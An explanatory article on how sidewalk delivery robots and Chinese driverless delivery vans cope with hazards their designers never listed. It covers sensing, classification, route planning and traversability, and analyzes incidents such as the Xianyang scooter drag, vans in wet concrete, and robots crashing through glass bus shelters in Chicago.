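# How deployed delivery robots handle hazards their designers never listed

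## Delivery robots, their operating limits and what counts as a side effect

A delivery robot is a driverless, battery-powered vehicle that carries food, groceries or parcels on the last stretch of the trip to a customer. Small ones came to American campuses in 2019, when George Mason University in Virginia added a fleet of 25 to its meal plan. A surge in food orders during the COVID-19 pandemic brought them to more campuses and then to city neighborhoods. In China, parcel companies increasingly use a larger vehicle, similar to a van without a driver's seat.

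An unlisted hazard is a surface, object, boundary or situation that appears in neither a robot's design documents nor its tests. Industrial robots usually work behind fences, in spaces that engineers laid out for them, but delivery robots work on public streets, where new unlisted hazards appear all the time. For example, a contractor may pour concrete without telling anyone, and videos from China show delivery vans driving into freshly poured concrete.

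### Sidewalk robots and delivery vans

A sidewalk robot is a small delivery robot that travels at about walking speed on sidewalks and crosswalks. The largest fleet described here belongs to Starship, which two of Skype's early engineers and investors founded in 2014.

Starship Technologies' delivery robot weighs 25 kilograms with its flagpole and stands 57 centimeters high without it, according to the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry, *Starship Technologies Self-Driving Delivery Robot*. In April, Starship Technologies (2026) reported having more than 3,000 robots at some 300 locations in eight countries. They cross roads more than 125,000 times a day, or about 40 times per robot.

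Serve, an American company that began as a project inside the delivery firm Postmates, had more than 2,000 sidewalk robots at the end of 2025, according to Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, its annual report to investors. However, an average of only 792 robots, including the company's indoor hospital robots, made deliveries each day in the second quarter of 2026 (Serve Robotics, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported in April that Coco, based in Los Angeles, runs roughly 1,000 robots in the United States and Europe. Coco's current model weighs 45 kilograms according to There's AI For That's *Coco 2*, a directory entry and so weak evidence.

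Delivery robots travel at roughly walking speed on sidewalks, but they can go faster. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (Tong and Simoni, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 10 kilometers per hour. Sacra's investor profile, *Coco Robotics*, puts the sidewalk limit for Coco's robots at 5 miles (8 kilometers) per hour. The Coco 2 can also use streets and bike lanes, at up to 13 miles (21 kilometers) per hour (Jones, 2026, *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally*). Serve's third-generation robots can reach 11 miles (18 kilometers) per hour.

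A delivery van is a driverless cargo vehicle without a cab that uses streets or bicycle lanes; Chinese rules call it an unmanned delivery vehicle. Zelos, also called Jiushi, and Neolix dominate the Chinese market. Neolix has a large share of the fleet in Qingdao, an eastern port city, where the vans carry one tonne in six cubic meters of cargo space, reach 45 kilometers per hour and travel 200 kilometers on a charge, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Some newer models are trucks. The carmaker Dongfeng has announced a range that carries loads of 1 to 13.6 tonnes and uses driving technology it developed with Zelos.

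The difference in mass and speed matters a great deal in a collision because kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed. A 25-kilogram robot at 10 kilometers per hour has about 100 joules of kinetic energy, while the cargo alone in a full Qingdao van at top speed has about 78,000. Serve uses the same physics to argue that its robots are safer than cars. The argument is sound for collisions but doesn't apply to blocked sidewalks.

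Counts of China's vans differ. The China Communications and Transportation Association counted 47,000 in the first quarter of 2026, up from around 10,000 in 2024. China Daily's *Autonomous vehicles working in public service sector set to surge* reports that count and attributes 25,000 of the vans to Zelos and 17,000 to Neolix. An industry white paper, which Internet Info Agency (2026) summarized without naming, reported about 22,000 vans sold in 2025 and a national fleet above 30,000.

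Growth could explain part of the gap, since the lower figure is for 2025 and the white paper forecasts sales of 89,000 for 2026, but it probably does not explain all of it. 李 (2026), in *CES 2026:新石器无人车首秀 发布下一代无人驾驶物流解决方案*, reported Neolix's own total of more than 16,000 vans by early January. If Neolix added only about a thousand in the first quarter, Zelos and the smaller firms would have had to add some 16,000 in three months. The two counts may include different vehicles, and Neolix's total is cumulative, so it may include vans no longer in service. On either count, China has at least five times as many delivery vans as Starship, Serve and Coco have sidewalk robots.

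### The driving loop and where a hazard slips through

Sidewalk robots and delivery vans repeat broadly the same loop as they move. Sensors measure the surroundings, and perception software sorts the measurements into known classes of object and free space. A planner then looks for the best-scoring path through the free space, and the motors move the vehicle along it. When the loop fails to produce a usable path, a remote operator, who watches the robots and can advise or steer them, may step in.

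**Sensing.** Serve's robots carry cameras, ultrasonic sensors and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Coco Robotics' *Meet Coco 2* lists lidar, cameras and GPS. Neolix relies heavily on cameras, and the company says its vans can locate themselves to within centimeters without a high-definition map. Mixing sensor types helps because they fail in different conditions. Darkness degrades a camera image, for example, but doesn't affect lidar. Some hazards still produce no usable signal. Clean glass lets most laser light through, and a camera image of it shows mainly the street behind. Other hazards depend on properties the sensors don't measure. Lidar can show that a slab of concrete is flat, but not whether it has hardened.

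**Sorting.** Serve's models identify sidewalk surfaces, intersections, doorways, elevators, traffic signals, obstacles, pedestrians and vehicles, and they project where moving things will go. Any such set of classes is finite. A standard classifier computes a score *z* for each of its *K* classes and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

The classifier's probabilities always add up to one across the listed classes, even when the object fits none of them. It could label a tarpaulin over an open trench "sidewalk surface" with high confidence, because the tarpaulin looks more like a sidewalk than a pedestrian or a traffic signal. A broad class such as "obstacle" catches many unfamiliar things that stand up from the ground, but it does little for flat hazards. The software may treat ground that it does not mark as occupied as free space by default.

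Coco describes its software as "end-to-end neural networks", a term that usually means one trained system that turns sensor data into driving commands, with no hand-written classes in between. Hazards can still fall outside the range of situations in the training data, which engineers find harder to inspect than an explicit list.

**Planning.** Tong and Simoni, who study how a sidewalk robot should choose its route, write the basic problem as

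min { cᵀx : x ∈ X }

The sidewalk network has *n* segments. The vector *x* represents a route, with a one for each segment the route uses and a zero for every other. The vector *c* holds the cost of each segment, so cᵀx is the total cost of the route. *X* is the set of all routes that connect the start and destination. Moment-to-moment steering is a different task, but planners often treat it similarly, using small patches of ground instead of whole segments. Each patch then needs a traversability value, which estimates whether the robot can drive over it and at what cost.

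Suppose that a robot can go 10 meters straight ahead through wet paint or 14 meters around it. If its planner minimizes only distance, it will choose the straight path, even if the perception software has correctly labeled the paint. It will choose the detour only if someone has set a penalty of more than 4 meters for crossing wet paint. A robot can therefore detect and classify a hazard correctly without changing what it does.

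Tong and Simoni's own contribution is a more cautious planner, and it shows how far caution of this kind reaches. They simulate robots among pedestrians and obstacles, collect many observations of travel time, and build from them a set *U* of plausible cost vectors. The planner then minimizes the worst case:

min over x ∈ X of [ max over u ∈ U of uᵀx ]

In a simulation of central Stockholm, routes from this family of methods were more reliable than ordinary shortest paths when sidewalk conditions varied. But the method only handles uncertainty about travel time, which the model already includes. Wet paint takes no longer to cross than dry paint, so widening *U* will not make the planner avoid it.

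Each Serve supervisor watches several robots by video over the mobile network and helps at intersections or when a robot cannot get through. At Coco, the operator's screen shows the expected arrival time, navigation directions, obstruction alerts and a troubleshooting guide. Starship says its robots drive without active human supervision.

An operator can catch what the software missed, but only if something prompts the operator to look. Serve's supervisors assist in "specific, predefined situations", so their help also depends on a list. If the software mistakes a hazard for ordinary sidewalk, it may not call a supervisor. The operator can also be the one who misses the hazard, if the software flags something and stops the robot but the operator judges from video that the way is clear and sends it on. Serve's automatic braking overrides a supervisor's command that would put the robot at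 risk of collision. Driving through wet paint wouldn't cause a collision, so the brake probably wouldn't prevent it.

Companies do extend their lists of hazards. Coco's robots spend about a week mapping a new city before launch, and its staff and software keep the maps current. The company stores what its robots encounter, such as fallen e-scooters and construction zones, so that the rest of the fleet can use it, and has begun to share the data with BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. Serve adds unusual cases from daily operation to its training data. These methods work best for hazards that recur or stay in place. They also depend on somebody recognizing that a trip went wrong, and the record may look normal if a robot crosses fresh paint but delivers its order on time.

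### Operating limits, safe stops and side effects

The operational design domain is the set of conditions (place, surface, weather, traffic and connectivity) in which engineers designed a system to work. Serve and Starship both describe their robots as Level 4, meaning that they can drive without human help inside that domain. For a Coco robot, the domain includes a thin layer of snow but not a snowbank. Coco equips its robots for snow and ice, but Jones, walking through New York after a blizzard, noted that one would need legs to get over the mounds on the sidewalks. 殷 and 龚 (2026) reported in *告别单一里程竞赛 安全自证成自动驾驶行业准入核心门槛* that a Chinese national standard due to take effect in July 2027 will require makers of highly automated vehicles, mainly passenger and goods vehicles in the ordinary road classes, to state such limits and plan for situations beyond them.

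A robot can encounter an unlisted hazard while staying inside its operating domain. A dry sidewalk at noon, with few pedestrians and a strong phone signal, may satisfy every condition in the domain's description and still have wet paint across it.

A minimal risk condition is the stable state, usually a stop, that a system must reach when it cannot safely continue. On Serve's robots, a mechanical brake stops the robot completely if the power, electronics or computer fails. That is a good outcome on a wide sidewalk, but halfway across a crosswalk it leaves a low object in the path of cars. The brake works without a computer, so it cannot move the robot somewhere safer. Because these robots cross roads so often, some faults will occur during crossings.

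A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require and that somebody minds. ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) describes an example. Several Coco robots were leaving their station to start the day when an error made them reroute at the same moment, and they bunched up on the sidewalk, where a woman out for a run filmed them. The article mentions no collision or injury, but the robots occupied a stretch of sidewalk that other people wanted to use, and no delivery required them to. Every trip changes the world in ways the task does not require, such as leaving tire marks on damp pavement, but most of these changes are not side effects because nobody minds them. No sensor on the robot directly measures whether somebody minds.

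### Who bears the harm

Harm to the robot itself falls on its owner. When a Serve robot breaks down or runs out of battery, the company has to send someone to repair or fetch it, so it has a commercial reason to make its planner avoid whatever strands robots. Obstacle detection and emergency braking exist to prevent harm to people, especially from collisions, and injuries bring legal claims.

Protection is weaker against harm to property or to other people's use of the street. Such harm falls on outsiders, is often small in any one instance, and may leave no trace in the robot's data. Route planning can easily leave it out. Tong and Simoni cite Jennings and Figliozzi (2019), who put the share of travel time that sidewalk robots spend waiting for pedestrians at 30 percent, and Gehrke and colleagues (2023), who found in video from a university campus that pedestrians changed course to avoid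 robots. A planner that minimizes the robot's travel time takes the waiting into account but not the pedestrians' detours.

Stopping can also move harm from one of these groups to another. A robot that stops to protect itself or to avoid hitting someone may block the people behind it.

The companies that run delivery robots and the cities that license them have to work out how to specify the harms to avoid when the list is never complete. They also have to decide when a robot should stop rather than go on, since stopping can do harm too.

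## Delivery vans in China on wet concrete, floodwater and a fallen scooter

On the morning of April 8, 2025, in Xianyang, a city next to Xi'an in Shaanxi province, a Zelos van on a run for the parcel company ZTO Express caught a fallen electric scooter with its left front wheel and drove on. Videos of Chinese delivery vans in trouble are easy to find, but few come with a date, a street and a reply from the company. This incident has all three, along with a record timed to the second.

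### The Xianyang scooter

The timings come from the van's monitoring video, which a local newspaper described the same day. AI Incident Database's *A delivery truck in Shaanxi province was unaware that it had dragged* (2025) carries a translation of the report, which gives this sequence:

- **9:11:32.** The van reaches an intersection and waits at a red light. After the light turns green, it also waits for a pedestrian on the crosswalk.
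- **9:11:41.** In the middle of the intersection, the van's left front wheel hits the front wheel of a scooter lying on the road. The scooter's wheel jams in the gap at the van's wheel.
- **9:11:44.** The van slows noticeably, then returns to normal speed and leaves the intersection with the scooter attached.
- **9:13.** A passing vehicle comes across the van, which is still dragging the scooter.

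Nine seconds is very little time for the van to wait at a red light, encounter a pedestrian and cross half an intersection, so the first timestamp may mark the end of the wait. The later timestamps, which matter more, show that the van slowed three seconds after the contact and that another road user saw it more than a minute after that. Someone eventually stopped the van manually, but the report does not give the time.

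Zelos replied that afternoon that the scooter was left over from an earlier traffic accident and that nobody was hurt in the accident involving its van. It said it had taken the van out of service and was working with the traffic police. According to its logs, the perception software detected abnormal road conditions before the contact but failed to assess the shape of the fallen scooter accurately. After the wheel touched the scooter, a hardware module triggered "level-three" braking, which met the preset safety standard. ZTO gave the reporter no clear answer.

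The newspaper wrote that the van failed to detect the scooter in advance, which seems to contradict the logs. AI Incident Database's *Jiushi Autonomous Delivery Vehicle Reportedly Dragged Fallen Electric Scooter During Delivery Run* (2026) summarizes company statements that could reconcile the two. According to the company, the van tried to avoid the scooter but misjudged its shape and position. On this account, the software detected an obstacle and planned a reasonable path around it, but had its outline wrong. A planner usually keeps a margin around whatever the perception software outlines. If the outline stops 30 centimeters short of the scooter's front wheel and the margin is 20 centimeters, the van will still clip the wheel by 10 centimeters.

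The braking claim is harder to judge, because the reported statement does not spell out the standard. It probably has a form like this, where *δ* is the time allowed for a response:

contact at time *t* ⇒ braking begins by time *t* + *δ*

If *δ* was three seconds or more, the van complied. It would have complied just as well if it had then dragged the scooter across the city, because the condition places no limit on anything the van does after braking. A condition that rules out the dragging would have to govern the restart:

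contact at time *t* ⇒ speed returns to zero and stays there until something confirms that the wheels are clear

Engineers use "verification" to mean checking that a system meets its written specification, and "validation" to mean checking that the specification captures what people need. Zelos replied with a verification result, but the public's complaint was about validation, so both can be right.

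The second condition is not obviously better everywhere, because a van that stops dead whenever a wheel touches a plastic bag will block many intersections. Slowing, clearing the intersection and then stopping at the curb would have been a defensible response to a light object, and the van did the first two. With a person under the wheel, those two steps would be the worst choice. The right response depends on what the wheel has hit, which the software had misidentified.

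Carscoops, which places the incident in Xi'an, reported that Zelos called it the first of its kind and promised to improve how its software handles oddly shaped obstacles. The next day, another Zelos van ran into the back of a parked SUV at low speed. Zelos said a person was driving that van remotely with the autonomous functions switched off, so human control might not have prevented the scooter incident either.

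### What the viral clips can establish

The videos that made the vans famous are much weaker evidence. On January 11, 2026, an X user posted a compilation captioned "Nothing stops them", which had more than 6.1 million views by March, according to The Daily Dot's *China’s driverless vans are delivering the package* (2026). The compilation shows vans bouncing over unpaved ground, swerving across grain and driving into wet cement. The Express Tribune's *Driverless delivery vans in China go viral for causing road chaos* adds that workers were trying to stop the van that entered the concrete, and that another van kept moving with a motorcycle wedged under its wheel arch.

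Other clips show vans pushing against barriers or driving down a shallow river. In an Instagram video, an elderly woman pushes against a van to keep it off vegetables she has laid out on the road to dry. Internet Info Agency (2026) describes a van that sped over potholes and nearly lost control, one that drove into floodwater and floated, and one that kept delivering after a wheel came off.

None of these accounts gives a place, a filming date or an operator. The Express Tribune found no company statements with the clips and could not establish whether the vans caused damage or needed recovery. The clips may also be older than their posting dates. The motorcycle clip could be the Xianyang footage, which was nine months old by then. If the videos are genuine, they show that a van has driven into fresh concrete at least once.

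Vehicles with expensive sensors can make the same mistake. In August 2023, a Cruise robotaxi drove into a San Francisco construction site and sank its front wheels into wet concrete, as Mihalascu (2023) reported in *Cruise AV Robotaxi Gets Stuck In Wet Concrete In San Francisco*.

Viral clips cannot show how often vans do this. People post videos of a van bouncing violently, but not of the thousands that deliver parcels without incident. The clips also miss some incidents, since a van that leaves ruts in fresh concrete at three in the morning may go unfilmed. Calculating a rate requires the total number of incidents and the distance driven, and the clips provide neither.

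虎嗅网's *公安部新规实施后深圳无人配送车7月成绩单亮眼 合规率91.8%与停车投诉暴露深层问题* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that, by Shenzhen's own figures, the city's delivery vans had 0.35 traffic accidents per 10,000 kilometers in July 2026. They drove a little more than 200,000 kilometers that month, so they had about seven accidents. With so few accidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.14 to 0.72. According to the article, ordinary city cars have 1.5 to 2 accidents per 10,000 kilometers, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the vans drive at no more than 30 kilometers per hour and keep mostly to side roads and bicycle lanes.

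The figure is reassuring about collisions, but it probably leaves out most of what the clips show, because a van that ruins a slab or somebody's harvest has not necessarily had a traffic accident. Some of these incidents may be included in the same report's compliance figure. The vans complied with operating rules on 91.8 percent of runs, so about one run in twelve involved a violation. The report doesn't break down the violations, but the article infers that they include leaving the registered route, speeding, and straying into roadworks because a map was out of date. Of these, only straying into roadworks has much to do with wet concrete.

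Accident counts also include failures to handle hazards that designers must have listed, such as a stationary car ahead. On June 22, 2026, a Neolix van in Qingdao hit a Tesla waiting at a traffic light and pushed it into a small truck. The Tesla's driver suffered a head injury, and the company accepted full responsibility, according to 熊 (2026), in *无人送货车导致连续追尾，带出太多问题*.

### Why flat surfaces defeat obstacle detection

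Regulators, like the designers of obstacle detectors, think mainly of things that stick up from the ground. Beijing's trial product requirements for driverless delivery vehicles, *北京市无人配送车产品要求（试行）*, call for sensors that capture the surroundings in three dimensions, especially the position, speed, heading and predicted path of moving obstacles. Wet concrete is flat and doesn't move, so it isn't the kind of hazard these requirements emphasize.

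The problem becomes clearer in the map that many robots build from their sensors. A common kind, the occupancy grid, divides the ground into small cells and stores for each one the probability *p* that something occupies it. The software usually keeps this as log odds,

ℓ = ln[p / (1 − p)]

because each new reading then simply adds to the total or subtracts from it. Suppose a cell starts at *p* = 0.5, where ℓ is zero, and a scan that finds nothing there subtracts 0.85. After five such scans ℓ is about −4.2, and *p* has fallen to 1.4 percent.

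Each scan of wet concrete detects nothing standing there, so the van's map assigns a higher and higher probability to the cell being empty. The cell is empty, but the map doesn't include whether the ground can support the van or how much it would cost to pour the slab again.

Still water can reflect a van's laser beam away from the sensor, so that no signal returns, and a camera may record mostly reflected sky. Neither reading shows whether the water is a puddle or a flooded underpass. The depth matters because light vans can float in shallow water. Beijing's requirements limit an empty van to 750 kilograms, 3 meters in length and 1.1 meters in width. A watertight box of that weight and footprint would float once the water stood about 23 centimeters above its underside, because it would then displace roughly 750 kilograms of water. A real van lets water in and so floats less readily, but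 its tires lose grip well before it floats.

**Potholes** do have a shape that lidar can measure, but the near rim hides most of it. If a sensor at height *h* looks at a hole of width *w* from a distance *d*, it can see down the far wall only to a depth of about

w × h / d

From 10 meters away, a sensor mounted 1.5 meters above the ground can detect surfaces up to 7.5 centimeters down in a hole half a meter wide. The van has to come within 5 meters for the sensor to reach 15 centimeters down. A fast van may therefore be too close to brake by the time its sensor can measure the hole's depth.

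Delivery vans can easily drive over crops left on the road to dry, since a layer of grain is a few centimeters thick and gives way under a tire. The grain matters only because it is somebody's food or income. Drying crops on the road is common in China, and nearly every resident of a farming district could have named this hazard, but The Daily Dot suggests that the vans' makers failed to account for it.

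People nearby often know about hazards that the sensors miss. The workers in the concrete video knew that the slab was wet and were trying to stop the van. Software that treats pedestrians only as moving objects would predict where the workers were going to walk and steer clear of them. To respond to their warning, it would have to recognize their gestures as a sign that the ground might not be drivable. A simpler rule might work nearly as well. The van would stop and call a remote operator whenever someone blocked its path and signaled to it.

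### Estimating traversability

A traversability estimate is the penalty a planner assigns to crossing a patch of ground. It can be based on the patch's shape and appearance, how the wheels behave, and records of earlier drives.

The geometric method fits a flat plane to the lidar points in a patch. It then measures how steeply the plane tilts, how high any step is, and how far the points scatter around the plane. A simple cost adds these up, each as a fraction of the most the vehicle can handle:

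cost = a × (slope / max slope) + b × (step / max step) + c × (roughness / max roughness)

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* reflect how much each term affects the vehicle. The method works well on rubble, curbs and shallow potholes. On a freshly smoothed slab of wet concrete, all three terms are close to zero, so the method rates it as one of the best surfaces on the street.

Appearance can help a van identify wet concrete, which is often darker and shinier than dry concrete. A neural network trained on labeled photographs can use such differences to tell surfaces apart, as it does with grass and gravel. But ordinary pavement is also dark and shiny after rain, so a van that avoided every such surface couldn't operate on wet days. Context is a better clue than color because new slabs often have wooden forms, cones or a parked mixer around them, but the network will learn to use that context only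 if its training images contain enough of it.

Wheel slip measures the ground directly. It compares the speed of the tire's surface with the speed of the vehicle:

slip = (ωr − v) / (ωr)

Here *ω* is the rate at which the wheel turns, *r* is its radius and *v* is the vehicle's actual speed. If the tire turns at 3 meters per second but the van advances at only 1.8, slip is 0.4, and the van is probably sinking or spinning its wheels. High slip would reveal a problem in wet concrete even if the road looked normal on camera. By then a wheel would already have damaged the slab, but the van could still stop before crossing all of it.

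Learning from experience is meant to provide the same information earlier. The van records its slip and vibration on each patch of ground and pairs them with a camera image of that patch taken a few seconds before. A network trained on these pairs predicts the slip and vibration ahead from the image alone. Nobody has to label the images by hand, and data from one van can improve predictions for the whole fleet.

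The method has two weaknesses for the hazards in the videos. It needs examples, and collecting each example of wet concrete damages somebody's slab. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, compares delivery robots to self-driving cars that encounter situations developers and simulators haven't yet modeled. A fleet that learns only from its own driving will have few records of those situations.

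The other, more basic weakness is that slip and vibration measure only how the ground affects the van, so they miss the damage the van does to drying grain. A van that drives over a harvest may record a smooth ride, and the network will then learn that grain is good to drive on. More driving would reinforce this mistake. Someone has to supply the missing information, by labeling crops as things to avoid or by reporting the damage so that the fleet can learn from it.

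Traversability methods look more useful against potholes and rough ground, which can damage the van itself, than against the other hazards in the clips. They may reduce the damage in wet concrete and shallow water. They do almost nothing to protect crops until a person adds a label.

### A wrong-way van and riders on a roof

Two better-documented cases from August 2026 did not involve ground conditions. In the first, on August 31, a Zelos van in Xi'an drove on the wrong side of Fangdong Street and blocked a bus. The man who filmed it told Beijing News, in *西安一无人配送车高峰期逆行挡停公交车* (2026), that school was letting out and every vehicle was waiting in line when the van signaled, pulled out and drove against the traffic. Zelos's customer service said the next day that it had shut the van down for debugging and that a route setting seemed to be the cause.

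If the route was set wrongly, the sensors and driving software may have worked properly while following a faulty instruction. The witness's description also fits a van whose software misclassified a line of waiting cars as an obstruction and tried to pass it. Zelos called its explanation preliminary, so the second possibility remains open.

Six weeks earlier, Zelos had announced the mass production of vans that drive without a high-definition map (白, 2026, *九识智能宣布L4级自动驾驶无图方案规模化量产*). Customers used to wait about a month before a new van could start work, and the company says this has fallen to as little as a day. No source links the wrong-way van to the new system, but staff have much less time to notice a route that runs against the traffic when a van is deployed in a day instead of a month.

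In the second case, a video showed two people lying on the roof of a Neolix van as it drove through traffic in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province. Neolix said its onboard recording showed three people, apparently minors, who had climbed up while the van waited at a red light, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *郑州新石器无人车顶趴着三人随行！* (2026). The company reported the matter to the traffic police.

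The company's explanation changed within a day. On August 30 a customer service agent said the system might miss people who stayed out of the cameras' view and under the van's load limit, which suggests a blind spot, as China.com's *无人快递车客服回应车顶趴人 视野盲区引关注* (2026) reported. On August 31 the company told Southern Metropolis Daily, in *新石器再回应“人趴在无人车随行”* (2026), that the sensors had captured the climbers. It said they had climbed quickly while the van was standing still, something partly blocked the view, and their movements did not match its existing risk model. Their weight was also below the threshold for a load alarm, so nothing triggered the system to brake or pull over.

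The later account is more specific and less flattering to the company, and both are reasons to prefer it. It also closely resembles the Xianyang case. In both, the sensors detected something, but the software had no category for it that would have led to the right action.

The weight threshold shows how a sensible check can miss an unlisted hazard. An overload alarm protects the axles and brakes. Neolix vans in Qingdao carry a tonne, and three teenagers weigh perhaps 150 kilograms. If the Zhengzhou van was of a similar size, their weight would not have set off the alarm unless the van was already nearly full. The software could have used the same sensor to check for weight added at a red light with the doors shut, which cargo would not normally cause. The designers seem not to have written that test, presumably because they had not thought of passengers.

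In July, Neolix had advertised a library of more than 100,000 scenarios for its driving software, automatic safe stops after extreme faults and round-the-clock remote monitoring, according to China.com's *无人配送车行业出现首个公司级安全委员会* (2026), which reads like a press release. A safe stop depends on the system recognizing a fault, and in Zhengzhou every component was apparently working. Neolix has since promised to add people on a van's roof to its risk model, to make remote staff quicker to spot odd behavior, and to send more inspectors to its main routes. The change to the risk model covers one more hazard. Quicker remote staff could also help with hazards that nobody has listed yet, provided that they are watching the van involved.

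More sensitive detection can also make vans stop unnecessarily. In Xi'an on November 24, 2026, a vegetable delivery van run by a company called Caiyiluo stood at a green light for several minutes with nothing in front of it, while several buses lined up behind. Caiyiluo told Ifeng that the cameras were rather sensitive and had probably detected an obstacle that wasn't there (*无人配送车停路口不走，多辆公交车被堵*, 2026). The van could not recover by itself and had to wait for remote staff to move it.

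## Glass bus shelters in Chicago and police tape in Los Angeles

The vegetable van in Xi'an probably stopped for an obstacle that did not exist. Eight months earlier, two sidewalk robots in Chicago made the opposite error and drove through the glass walls of bus shelters. The robots, from different companies, crashed within two days of each other, so news reports tended to treat them as a pair. The companies gave different explanations, one of which involves a person.

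### Two crashes with different causes

On Sunday, March 22, 2026, a Serve robot named Nasir was driving past a bus shelter at Grand and Racine avenues in the West Town neighborhood. Popular Science reports that it was almost halfway past when it veered toward the shelter. Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago* describes security footage of the robot rolling straight into a side panel, which shattered over the robot and the sidewalk. The owner of the footage said the crash happened in the morning, but GRASP Lab puts it at about 4 p.m.

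Serve later said that all three of the robot's sensor systems had missed the glass at once, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *Delivery robot apologizes in new bus shelter ad after shattering glass* (2026). Ali Kashani, the company's chief executive, calls the design a "Swiss cheese" approach, in which every layer of protection has holes and a crash happens only when the holes line up. The sensor failure explains why the robot didn't stop, but Serve's statements don't address why it turned. The planner may have treated the shelter as open space and found a shorter path through it.

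The second crash happened at about 8:30 a.m. on Tuesday, March 24, at North Avenue and Larrabee Street. Carl Hansen, Coco's head of government relations and of safety, attributed it to dull light, which made the glass hard for the robot's sensors to detect, and to a remote operator's decision to steer around one of the shelter's posts and through the shelter. He said the crash "was not a sensor malfunction", which is consistent with his point about the light, because a working sensor can still fail to detect clean glass. Coco also ruled out an error in the robot's estimate of its own position. Some people online had suspected a camera-based positioning system that the company had just begun to introduce, which was trained partly on images from *Pokémon Go* players.

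A person always monitors a Coco robot, while Serve's robots mostly drive themselves. Serve Robotics argues in its annual report that robots relying mainly on human oversight cannot reach the highest level of safety, because people make mistakes. Coco's crash supports that argument, but Serve's crash shows that layers of sensors can fail too. Two crashes are too few to show which approach is safer.

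Neither crash injured anyone, and both companies took responsibility for the cost of repairs. Coco said it was the first collision of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries. With only one event, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 40 million miles to one in 180,000. The number of shelters the robots had passed safely would be a more useful measure than miles, since most miles involve no bus shelter. There must have been many, as CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter* mentions that CBS cameras caught another company's robot safely travelling the same stretch of Grand Avenue.

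### Why cameras and lidar miss clean glass

When light meets glass head-on, each surface reflects a fraction

R = [(n − 1) / (n + 1)]²

where *n* is the refractive index, a measure of how much the material slows light. For ordinary glass *n* is about 1.5, so each surface reflects 4 percent and a pane with two surfaces reflects about 8 percent. Nearly all the rest goes through. A lidar beam therefore usually measures the distance to whatever stands behind the pane. The reflected part leaves at the mirror angle, so it returns to the sensor only if the beam hits the glass almost squarely.

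A pair of cameras has a different problem. Software compares the two images, finds the same point in both, and computes its distance as

distance = f × B / s

where *f* is the focal length, *B* is the gap between the cameras and *s* is how far the point shifts from one image to the other. This calculation needs a recognizable point on the surface. Clean glass has none, as Ashish Deelip Ghatge, a robotics engineer, explains in The Food Institute's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Chicago Bus Shelters*. The software may instead match points on the street behind the glass and correctly compute how far away the street is.

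Dirt helps robots detect glass because it scatters light in all directions and gives cameras some texture to match. *Smart Guiding Glasses for Visually Impaired People in Indoor Environment* (2017) reports that a navigation aid with a depth camera avoided frosted glass 98.93 percent of the time but did very poorly with clear glass. Vijay Kumar, the University of Pennsylvania engineer, says that winter grime makes bus shelters easier to detect and that a rainstorm can wash it off. A robot could therefore pass a shelter safely all winter and fail to detect it the morning after rain.

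Ultrasound avoids this problem because sound barely enters glass. The reflected fraction depends on each material's acoustic impedance *Z*, which is its density times the speed of sound in it:

reflected fraction = [(Z_glass − Z_air) / (Z_glass + Z_air)]²

Glass reflects over 99.9 percent of ultrasound, whether it is clean or dirty, because its acoustic impedance is more than 30,000 times that of air. An ultrasonic sensor significantly improved the 2017 navigation aid. In *Saranga* (2026), researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute used ultrasound on a palm-sized drone, with obstacles made of clear plastic film less than 0.02 millimeters thick.

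But Serve's robots already carry ultrasonic sensors. Serve has not named the three systems that missed the shelter, so ultrasound may have been one of them. If it was, the angle of the glass could explain the miss. Glass reflects sound much as a mirror reflects light, so an angled pane sends the echo away from the sensor. A robot driving alongside a panel would get little echo from it until it turned. At 1.5 meters per second and half a meter from the glass, it would then have a third of a second to stop. This explanation fits the footage of Nasir, but it's only a guess.

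### What the University of Pennsylvania sensor can do

*Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (Hopkins, Murali and colleagues, 2025) describes a 280-gram drone that combines the two kinds of signal. Its time-of-flight camera measures distance by timing the return of its own infrared light. In the camera's images, a glass pane looks like a hole, except for a small bright speckle where the light hits the pane squarely and reflects straight back. The speckle gives the true distance to the glass, and its position in the image shows which way the pane faces.

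The software finds glass in four steps:

1. The ultrasonic sensor measures the distance to the nearest thing ahead, and the software deletes everything in the depth image that lies well beyond it. This removes objects behind the glass.
2. Two filters search what remains for a bright spot inside a dark ring.
3. Further checks reject spots that are not round enough, that do not have empty space around them, or that do not persist from one image to the next.
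4. The software fills the empty region around the speckle with the speckle's distance, tilted to match the pane. The planner can then treat the glass as a solid wall.

Hopkins and colleagues measured recall, the share of the glass present that the system detected:

| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Single pane, head-on | 96% |
| Single pane, at a 5-degree angle | 83.3% |
| Objects behind the pane, head-on | 79.6% |
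| Objects behind the pane, at a 5-degree angle | 41.3% |
| Room with glass on half its sides | 78.9% |
| Hallway with glass on one side | 62% |
| Building floor with a glass-walled center | 50.4% |

Ultrasound helped when the drone faced the glass. With objects behind the pane, removing ultrasound lowered recall from 79.6 to 65.7 percent. At a 5-degree angle, ultrasound made no difference to recall, partly because those tests did not always have an object right behind the speckle.

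A bus shelter resembles the harder tests because it has a street behind it and robots usually approach it at an angle. In the real buildings, stickers on some panes and objects within 10 centimeters of the glass also kept the speckle from forming, which a designer might not expect. All the tests took place indoors. Outdoors, infrared light from the sun can swamp this kind of camera.

The software's update rate also matters. The drone normally ran the software twice a second, and at that rate a robot moving at Coco's sidewalk speed limit would travel 1.1 meters between updates. At the software's maximum of ten updates per second, it would travel 22 centimeters. The method uses little computing power and could be a useful addition to a sidewalk robot, but these results don't show that it would have prevented either crash.

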